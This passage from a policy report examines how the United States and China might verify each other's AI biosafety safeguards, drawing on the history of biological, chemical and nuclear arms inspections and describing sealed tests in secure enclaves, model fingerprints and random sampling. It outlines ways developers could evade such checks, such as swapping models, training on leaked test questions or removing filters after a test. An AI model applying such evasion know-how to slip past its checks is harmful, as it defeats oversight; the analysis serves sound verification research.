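The states would also have to decide what to measure a new model against. If they permitted any model that was only slightly more dangerous than those already available, the limit would rise with each release. For example, if each release could be 10% more capable than the last on an agreed test, after five releases the newest model would be about 61% more capable than the original. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but as the technology improved it would cover more models, including many that added little to what people could already download. A fixed threshold that both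 states review every year seems the better choice, because they could only raise it openly.

Tests, data rules and thresholds do nothing about models that are already public. Writing for the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, Goldsmith recommends that the United States build a biological intelligence capability to watch for misuse of these models. It would draw on several agencies, industry and allies to monitor open-source and dark-web forums for signs that people are collaborating on dangerous biological models. Goldsmith thinks Washington should not rule out exchanging intelligence with China, though he doesn't propose a joint monitoring body.

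Exchanging warnings about the misuse of open models seems feasible because neither state would have to admit inspectors or reveal how it gathers information. If American analysts found a group adapting an open model to design a toxin, they could warn Beijing without saying how they knew. The same secrecy would weaken the exchange, since neither side could tell what the other was withholding. Goldsmith acknowledges that people in open-source communities often use pseudonyms and that nobody can search the whole internet. Someone working alone with a downloaded model might never post anything for analysts to find. Goldsmith also recommends common standards for screening laboratory work on harmful agents. Screening might still catch that person, who would need materials as well as a model.

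## What happened when states tried to verify bans on biological and other weapons?

Two governments can exchange warnings without admitting inspectors, but when rivals are bound by a treaty, each has reason to check whether the other is complying. States have tried for half a century to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, with little success. Inspectors of chemical and nuclear weapons have done better, partly because they look for things that are easier to recognise.

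### A ban without inspectors

The BWC's negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union refused them, and Western governments, which saw little military value in biological weapons, decided that an unverified ban was better than none. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that also made ordinary medicines, which gave it good cover.

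In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to inspect the site. American scientists argued for years over whether the meat story could be true. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme.

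### Reciprocal visits in the 1990s

Pasechnik's account led to the closest thing rival states have had to reciprocal biological inspections. British and American specialists visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991, and a Soviet team visited American sites that December. In a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992, Russia said it had ended its offensive programme. The three governments also agreed to allow visits to non-military biological sites, with protection for commercial secrets, and planned to extend the visits to military sites later.

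The visits to non-military sites took place in 1993 and 1994 but settled little. In Russia, the Western teams saw plants that looked to them like former weapons factories, and they didn't believe the explanations they heard. Russian visitors reportedly had similar suspicions about a Pfizer site in Indiana, where the US Army had built a plant to make biological weapons during the Second World War. Pfizer had long used the plant for antibiotics. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s with Russia's main military biological laboratories still closed to the Western teams.

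A treaty on AI safeguards would also exclude military laboratories, so it would resemble the part of this arrangement that went ahead, which is mildly encouraging. But visits to civilian sites did little to reduce suspicions about military ones, and there is no obvious reason why visits to AI companies would do more.

### VEREX, the protocol and the American refusal

In 1991 the BWC's members asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, studied 21 measures in 1992 and 1993, including declarations, satellite images, interviews, sampling and inspections. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could make cheating harder to hide. Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995.

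By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Each state would declare its biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new international organisation would visit a random selection of these sites, ask states to clarify doubtful declarations, and investigate suspected violations, including unusual outbreaks of disease.

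The United States rejected the text that July, along with the approach behind it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and that the visits would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The talks required consensus, so they could not continue without the United States. That September, press reports revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials insisted that this work was defensive and lawful, but it gave the government another reason to keep inspectors out.

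### Why biology is hard to inspect

The American objections had some substance, whatever the other motives. The BWC's ban depends on purpose, which an inspector can't see, since the same fermenter can grow microbes for a vaccine or a weapon. Lewis recalls that governments once considered restricting breweries because their equipment can produce biological weapons. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that, for this reason, some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

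Inspectors may therefore miss real violations and accuse innocent laboratories. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, two of which are secretly making weapons. They correctly flag a violator 90% of the time and wrongly flag an innocent laboratory 5% of the time. On average they will flag 1.8 violators and about 50 innocent laboratories, so fewer than 4% of their accusations will be right. A violator could then cite the false alarms and claim that the accusation against it was also false.

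Iraq provides examples of both success and error. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq. They compared trade records with Iraq's declarations and found that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow microbes, than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Checking records can therefore expose a hidden programme, but in this case it took four years, in a defeated country under sanctions. The United States and China would be unlikely to offer each other such access. The error came in 2003, when American officials announced that two captured Iraqi trailers were mobile germ laboratories. American investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons.

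The pharmaceutical industry worried about losing trade secrets as much as it worried about false accusations. A visitor who learned which microbial strain a company used, and how the company grew it, might be able to copy a product that had taken years to develop. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that laboratories can clean up quickly, so an inspector who arrives late may find nothing.

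### The declarations that remain

Without inspections, BWC members rely mainly on the yearly declarations they have exchanged since the 1980s. For most of that time, fewer than half of them took part. The 2025 report of the convention's support unit, cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review, lists 113 states that submitted a declaration, about 60% of the 189 members.

However, 74 of the 113 states that filed declarations kept them from the public. Only 39 states, about a fifth of the membership, published theirs. Nobody is responsible for checking whether declarations are true, and a state that files nothing faces no penalty. Under a similar system for AI safeguards, reports could soon come only from the developers and governments with the least to hide.

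### What worked for chemical and nuclear weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has most of the verification measures that the BWC lacks. It has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The OPCW, which implements the treaty from The Hague, employs its own inspectors. Members declare their stockpiles and the industrial plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors routinely visit declared sites, and any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects in another member state.

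By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all. Chemical companies had helped to design the inspection rules, which let a plant cover or withhold sensitive details if it can answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. But after Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, OPCW investigators found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

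Nuclear arms control was easier to verify when it covered large objects such as missiles. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Civilian nuclear material is harder to track, and before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared sites.

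AI safeguards have something in common with each of these cases.

| | Nuclear missiles | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | Missiles and launchers | Stockpiles, listed chemicals and plants | Laboratories, equipment and records | Filters, test results and records |
| Can they count or weigh it? | Yes | Mostly | No, since microbes multiply | No, since software copies easily |
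| Does compliance depend on purpose? | No | For many chemicals | Yes | Mostly no |

The bottom row gives the best reason to think that AI safeguards might be easier to verify than compliance with the BWC. An inspector can test whether a chatbot refuses a set of dangerous requests without knowing what its developer intends, and a second team can repeat the test. A disputed result in biology is much harder to settle because the argument is about what someone planned to do.

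Inspectors would also have fewer places to visit. Suppose a treaty covered 20 developers, one of which was cheating. With the same invented error rates as before, inspectors would on average flag 0.9 cheats and 0.95 innocent developers, so nearly half of their accusations would be right, compared with fewer than 4% for the laboratories. This depends on a high threshold for coverage, because a treaty that covered all 1,107 biological tools in the count Chan and colleagues cite would bring back the problem of false alarms.

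AI resembles biology in other respects. A model's weights and a company's training methods are at least as valuable as a drug company's strains, and far quicker to copy. Inspectors also can't be sure that a developer has shown them all its models, which is the problem the IAEA had in Iraq. Routine visits to declared developers would probably catch carelessness, such as a missing filter, much more often than deliberate concealment. The older treaties don't solve the technical problem of testing a model without learning its developer's secrets.

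Negotiators can also propose thresholds that favour their own side. Lewis writes that in talks on conventional arms China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Either government could do the same with a test of biological capability by favouring questions on which its rival's models score well.

### The American plan to verify the BWC with AI

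The United States seemed to reverse its position on BWC verification in September 2025. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The system would use AI to watch for biological weapons, whereas a safeguards treaty would require checks on the AI models themselves.

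Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the most detailed published account of it, reports that the White House released no document to explain it. In October, the United States (2025) repeated to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it would strengthen the convention with modern tools. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel, although the two governments agreed on little at the time.

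American officials gave more detail on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event during the BWC's annual meeting in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), described AI only as having "the potential to contribute" to implementation, verification and enforcement. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said AI could help states complete their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate attacks, and improve the screening of DNA orders. He also said that it could "possibly support eventual verification measures". In his closing paragraph he returned to verification and called for "new thinking", but did not mention AI.

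According to The Trench, whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, the event barely touched on verification. The speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone would prepare an AI system for the task, establish that it worked and keep states' confidence in it. The United States had also not submitted a working paper to the BWC group then discussing verification. When that group met again in August 2026, eleven months after the speech, the only working paper on the first day came from Iran. No fuller specification of the American system seems to have appeared since the speech.

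Fluegel is more hopeful, though he accepts the technical objections. He thinks diplomats have paid too much attention to whether AI can verify the treaty and too little to the political signal from a country that had resisted verification for decades. He suggests offering Washington projects it might like, such as giving poorer members American AI tools for biomedical research and for their declarations. But he warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already fading. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, also sees an opportunity in AI-based approaches, and a responsibility to use them in a way that builds confidence.

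A modest version of the system seems feasible. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review describes software that would compare declarations with public information, such as budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. If a laboratory that normally published a lot suddenly stopped, the software could flag the change. A human analyst would look into it, and other members could then question the government concerned. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial and says the software should only produce leads for people to follow up, not decide whether a state has broken the rules.

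Even this version would have trouble with missing data. If the software could use only public declarations, it would miss those of about four-fifths of member states. It would also flag open countries more often because they publish more, so a state could draw less attention by disclosing less. A hostile state might feed it false information. Governments would also have to agree on who runs the system, and some would object to control by the United States or a single company.

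### The BWC working group in 2026

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, which reopened discussion of verification after two decades of deadlock. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it didn't. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that December, according to The Trench, and the meeting ended after one day.

The group met again in February 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports one clear point of agreement among members, that the next review conference, held about every five years, should create a further working group on compliance and verification. They disagree about what that group should discuss. Some insist that verification works only if every measure is legally binding, while others would combine binding and voluntary measures. The United States wanted to limit the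 discussion to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some of them would include Article X, on peaceful scientific cooperation, which matters a great deal to countries that import biotechnology.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Even so, the group may not be as close to success as it looks. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, so if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by any part of it. On the first day of that session, delegates reopened several paragraphs they had already accepted informally. The unsettled parts include some of the oldest disputes, such as trade restrictions, the powers of the annual meeting and when future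 bodies should need consensus.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the report's general direction in recent sessions. The United States objected to several narrower points. It questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in connection with verification, and it wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China has promoted. China replied that it would accept the verb "acknowledge" but nothing weaker. The two governments would probably take a long time to agree on the text of binding duties for AI companies, since they disagreed even over the wording about a voluntary code.

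The group's tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). The annual meeting, on 14–16 December, should set the dates of the review conference due in 2027. In early December the outcome is still open. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without a deal the whole process risked "imploding". Even a deal would only lead to more talks about verification, because the new group would still have to work out the measures and win agreement on them.

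### What one state can block

The BWC group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block it. The same rule hampered talks in November 2026 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The talks brought together in Geneva the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Brazil and six other countries had proposed that members begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

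After negotiating all night, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners saw only another two-year delay. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the BWC working group, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

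A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, so a few opponents can't block one, but its resolutions don't oblige any state to disarm. Diplomats therefore often have to choose between the Assembly and a forum where the major military powers can veto a text.

A treaty between two rivals avoids vetoes by third parties. Lewis thinks each additional participant makes agreement on AI harder, and the UN is the wrong place to begin. The chemical weapons ban offers a partial precedent for starting with two countries. In 1989, while worldwide talks dragged on, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical stockpiles and visit each other's sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature just over three years later.

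## How could one state check another's AI safeguards without learning its secrets?

If the United States and China began in the same way, by exchanging data and visiting each other's sites, each could still check compliance with some of the treaty's duties from home. Neither would need a visit to read the other's published laws or test its open-weight models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes testing an open-weight model in private as trivial compared with testing one whose weights are secret.

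Public chatbots are a little harder to check. An official in state B can open an account with a company in state A and see whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but can't be sure which model is answering. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit of online services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, in which a third of the services deviated from the published weights. The auditors could detect this because they had the published weights to compare with, which B would not have for a closed model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that a company can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name, so a chatbot that passed a test in May could behave differently in July.

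B can't check the remaining duties without A's cooperation. It can't see models that a company uses only internally, unpublished red-teaming results, or how well the company guards its weights. These are also what a company would least like to show a foreign government.

### The main methods and how ready they are

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify AI agreements since 2024, mostly for checking limits on computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, all aimed at finding unauthorised data centres or training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It has some bearing on biology, because one of its example rules would require developers to test how far a new model would widen access to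 weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it on a large scale.

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Use for biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Ready | Good, if the other state can check some of them |
| Inspections by people | Ready | Good for records, filters and security |
| Staff reports and interviews | Nearly ready | Good, especially for breaches that a company hides |
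| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Partly ready | Poor, since most of it measures computing power |
| Tests inside secure hardware | Pilot stage | Very good for a fixed test of a known model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research stage | Promising, but too slow for large models |

Declarations, such as the notice A sent about its chatbot Heron, take little effort and could start at once. A's signature alone gives B no reason to believe a declaration, but a written claim gives inspectors something definite to check, and a false one is itself a breach.

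Inspections need no new technology either. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI, and physical inspection was the only one in his verification group that he considered deployable now. For a biological treaty, inspectors could read the red team's report, compare the filter's logs with the company's incident reports, and check who has access to the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't be continuous, and filters are easy to change between visits.

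Employees are on site every day and could report breaches. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and close to ready, but can't say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A company that switched off a biological filter would probably have to keep several engineers quiet. Governments have some experience of paying for such reports. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle charges of misusing customers' funds, and the American financial regulator awarded $83 million to three whistleblowers.

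An employee who reports a company to a rival government risks prosecution as a spy, so the treaty would have to create a legal way to report, perhaps through a joint commission. A government might also stop its citizens from using it. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so employees could talk without having to seek out an inspector. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could set up such arrangements fairly quickly but shouldn't base an agreement on them alone.

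States could monitor chips and data centres with methods ranging from satellite images to meters inside the chips. Ansari thinks rough monitoring of power use is possible now, but that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a data centre's traffic in a way both sides could trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could give states practice for later AI agreements, though these checks detect violations rather than prevent them.

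B could use most of this equipment to measure how much computation A's companies were doing, but not to check whether their chatbots refuse to help with a virus. The more ambitious designs could also help B check filters by establishing which model produced which answer, but Baker and colleagues warn that many of these designs have not yet been built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

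In principle, cryptography offers the neatest solution. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that a particular set of weights satisfies a stated condition, without revealing anything else about the weights (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026). *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied an earlier version of the idea to test scores, though the proof also revealed the model's general architecture. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) rejected zero-knowledge proofs for large models because they are orders of magnitude slower than testing inside secure hardware.

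Such methods have also drawn interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the Tsinghua CISS website, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong concedes that the tests, tools and rules are far from settled, and wants scientists in both countries to build them now, while trust is scarce.

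### Checking the claim about Heron

Suppose B wants to check what A's notice says about Heron. According to A, Heron refuses at least 99% of dangerous biological requests when its safeguards are on. The two states have agreed on a test of 400 requests, with a list of subjects and a pass mark of 99%, and B has written the requests. (The figures are invented.)

The company first makes a digital fingerprint of Heron, called a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one of Heron's billions of weights produces a completely different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. The company sends the string to B before the test, so it can't later substitute another model and claim that it was Heron.

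The fingerprint has to cover Heron's filter and settings as well as its weights. Otherwise the company could pass the test, remove the filter, and still produce a matching fingerprint.

B then encrypts its 400 requests, because if the company saw them, it could train Heron to refuse those 400 and little else. B also gives A a fingerprint of the encrypted test, so that B can't swap in harder requests later.

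The model now has to process the requests on a computer that neither side can spy on or tamper with. The usual candidate is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of each program it has loaded and signs the list of fingerprints with a key derived from that secret. Both states check the signature and compare the list with the programs they agreed to run. The company sends in its model, and B sends its requests, only after these checks pass.

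Agreeing on the programs is hard because the code that runs Heron may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company hide parts of its code. Software would check that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

When the test ends, the enclave releases a short signed statement containing the fingerprints of the model and the test, along with the score. For example, 397 refusals out of 400 is a pass. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the statement goes into a public log so that neither side can quietly alter it. B learns that this version of Heron passed without seeing its weights, and the company doesn't see B's requests.

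B still needs to know that the company's customers are using the version that passed. Under the same design, the company also runs its public service inside enclaves. Before loading a model, each enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Every answer to a customer comes with a signed record of the model that produced it. If Heron's service had worked like this, its filter's failure in July would have changed the fingerprint, and B could have found out the same day.

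### How far trials have got

Organisations have tried most of these steps, but not between rival states or with the largest models. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic rehearsed a sealed biology test in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. Nothing in it was secret, since the model (GPT-2) and the questions were already public. Trask and colleagues add that the rehearsal used only five rows of the question set.

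Their own pilot, published in November 2026, used real secrets. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished requests from AILuminate, a safety test that covers hazards including biological weapons. They believe nobody had previously used the technology to protect both a company's leading-class commercial model and another organisation's private test. They say legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing.

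The pilot also shows that the method still requires a lot of trust. Using the approved list on all of Google's code would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code stayed hidden. AVERI, the research institute that ran the evaluation, accepted this, but a rival government probably wouldn't. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and vouched for the enclave, which used chips from Intel and Nvidia. In a similar test, China would have to trust three American companies not to work together against it, and the United States would be just as wary of Chinese chips.

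Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states would build, maintain and secure together. Nobody seems to have built one. It would deal with the problem of Google's cloud but not the problem of the chips, because nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The two states could take apart some chips from a batch, but they would have to trust the ones they used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Ansari responds to such doubts by arguing that treaty hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves evidence.

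Model size is another limit. Trask and colleagues ran their model on a single AI chip, but the largest models need many. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress a small Llama model to fit it into their enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary AI chip. Compression seems to explain part of that gap. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a similar loss could make a model look safer than it is.

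Their test cost about 22 times as much as the same work on an AI chip, mainly because it ran on ordinary processors. They expect suitable AI chips to reduce this to about five times, and Trask and colleagues cite an estimate of under 5% extra computation for their own setup. The higher cost would hardly matter for an occasional test of 400 requests, but it would matter much more for a public service with millions of users. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that running large models entirely inside enclaves is impractical because of the memory and speed they need. However, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that Microsoft already offers a service of roughly this kind, with a public record of which model versions it has approved.

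Even with perfect hardware, updates would make checking harder. A company that improves its filter every week would change the fingerprint each time and need 52 new tests a year. The treaty could let the company release urgent fixes immediately and test them within a few days, but B could not verify the updated filter until then.

A sealed test works well for duties that can be checked with a fixed list of requests and answers that a program can score. It works less well for red-teaming with Heron's safeguards off, because the testers improvise and need to read the answers. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's outputs themselves. If B's staff did this with an unguarded Heron, they might learn some dangerous biology. Another AI model could score the answers inside the enclave, but then both states would have to trust that model as well. Even a genuine score is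 only as informative as the test, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that no measurement yet reveals in advance what harm an AI system might do.

A sensible next step would be for American and Chinese institutes to repeat the British rehearsal with a public model and harmless questions, so that neither side would lose anything if it failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also envisages two states piloting verification with each other before extending it to others. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, though IFP's main concern is AI that automates AI research.

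### Sampling forty models

B couldn't fully check every model, so it would have to check a sample. Suppose A declares 40 models and one of them breaks the rules, for example because its filter doesn't work. If B picks 10 of the 40 at random each quarter and inspects them thoroughly, it has a 25% chance of finding the faulty model each time. The chance that B misses it in all four quarters is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so B has about a 68% chance of finding it within a year.

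B could be sure of finding it by inspecting a different 10 models each quarter, but companies would then know that a model inspected in January would not be inspected again until the next year. If B instead draws 10 at random from all the models each quarter, any model could be inspected again.

Suppose a sceptical official in B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A complies, and assumes that if A is cheating, it has one faulty model on the list. Out of 1,000 governments like A, the official would expect 200 to comply and 800 to cheat. All 200 honest governments would pass four rounds, and about 253 of the cheats would pass by luck. If A has a clean record after a year, it is one of those 453 governments, so the chance that it is honest is 200 in 453, or about 44%.

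The official still thinks A is probably cheating. But in the earlier payoff example, a government did better to impose safeguards once it saw more than a 25% chance that its rival would do the same. One clean round raises the official's estimate that A is complying to exactly 25%, and a second raises it to 31%. Verification can therefore change a government's decision long before the government is confident that its rival is complying. The 68% chance of detection is also well above the 20% that was enough to deter cheating when safeguards were expensive.

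These results depend on inspectors recognising a fault when they see one. If they notice it only 80% of the time, the chance of finding the faulty model within a year falls to 59%, and a year in which they find no fault raises the official's belief to 38%.

Models that A never declared are a bigger problem, because B draws its sample from A's list. If the official is sure that a cheat would leave the faulty model off the list, four clean rounds leave the official's belief that A is complying at 20%. If the official thinks that half of all cheats would do so, they raise it to only 28%. No number of clean rounds could raise it above one in three, because cheats with undeclared models would always pass.

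B would therefore need another way to find missing models, and methods built for limits on computing power are of little help. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the search for hidden computing sites is the first part to fail as the amount of computation that matters shrinks. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 leading AI chips. At a typical speed, a site of that size could repeat the training of Evo 2 in about a week, so a much smaller site could train a biological design tool. Ownership records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located only 15% of the total.

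However, hidden models probably matter less for this treaty than for one that limits computing power. A secretly trained model could violate such a limit even if nobody used it. A terrorist can misuse a model only by getting access to it, and a model that the public can reach is hard to hide from B. An undeclared model would still be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it, and A's military might have one. In those cases, B would have to rely on employees and its own intelligence agencies, as it does now.

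### Dangerous questions, export law and spies

A good test of whether a model can help with dangerous biology is sensitive, because its questions may point to the obstacles an attacker would have to overcome and show what the state that wrote them considers difficult. Developers can reduce the danger by testing with harmless stand-ins. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) mentions tests that ask a model to engineer a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one. A few questions about dangerous organisms would probably still be necessary, because a model might behave differently with a stand-in.

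The sealed test hides B's questions from A, so A has to accept a test it can't read. B could include unfair questions, or questions meant to draw out commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues call for "meta-evaluations", methods of showing that a private test does what its owner claims and nothing else. These methods are not yet well developed. A simpler precaution would be to run each secret test on an open-weight model that both states know well. If that model scored far worse on B's test than on other tests, A would have grounds to object.

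American law creates a further obstacle. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to share proprietary information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about biological agents designed or modified for military use. Test questions, a model's answers and the testers' reports can all fall under these rules. Confidential test results generally don't qualify for the exemption that covers most published information.

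Export controls apply even if nothing leaves the country. Under US law, an American who shows controlled test questions to a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office has exported them to Canada. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked the government for general permission to run such tests.

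The difficulty would be much greater for a treaty with China. The Commerce Department's rules let companies share some biological technology with members of the Australia Group without a licence. The group's 43 countries cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and they don't include China or Russia. The State Department's rules offer no comparable route for biological agents, even for close allies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose new exceptions for safety testing, but suggest limiting them to people from low-risk countries, which would presumably exclude Chinese inspectors.

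The United States would therefore have to write an exemption for the treaty into its rules, and China, which also has an export-control law, would probably have to do the same. Sealed tests might make this easier, since no foreign official could read the questions. Lawyers would still have to settle whether sending encrypted questions to a computer in China counts as an export.

Each government would also suspect the other's inspectors of spying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that an international AI inspection agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. A treaty between the two rivals can't exclude either of them, but it can limit what inspectors see. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors have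 no reason to go near it. A neutral third party could also watch the whole test and tell each side only what it needed to know. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that developers may be unwilling to give up that much control. Washington and Beijing would also have to find a third party they both trusted.

Secure hardware reduces the need for visitors but gives spies a different opportunity, because a company has to put its model inside a machine that the rival helped choose. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running each test in two enclaves from different manufacturers, and accepting the result only if both agree, would make results harder to forge but the model easier to steal. If a spy had an independent 5% chance of breaking into each enclave, for example, the chance of forging a result would fall from 5% to 0.25%, because the spy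 would have to break into both. The chance of stealing the model would rise from 5% to almost 10%, because breaking into either one would be enough. A company may find that risk too high for its most valuable model, and might prefer to have two foreign inspectors read its records in a locked room, without access to the weights.

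## Would checks on DNA orders be an easier place to start?

Two states could avoid most of these difficulties by starting with the companies that make DNA. Biologists usually order the genes they need online from these companies by submitting the sequence. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping. An AI model can propose a dangerous sequence, but someone still has to turn it into physical material. ChinaTalk has proposed that the United States and China put screening on the agenda of their AI talks.

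### From order to decision

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene that makes cells glow. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and finds no match. The supplier checks that the laboratory exists, then makes the gene.

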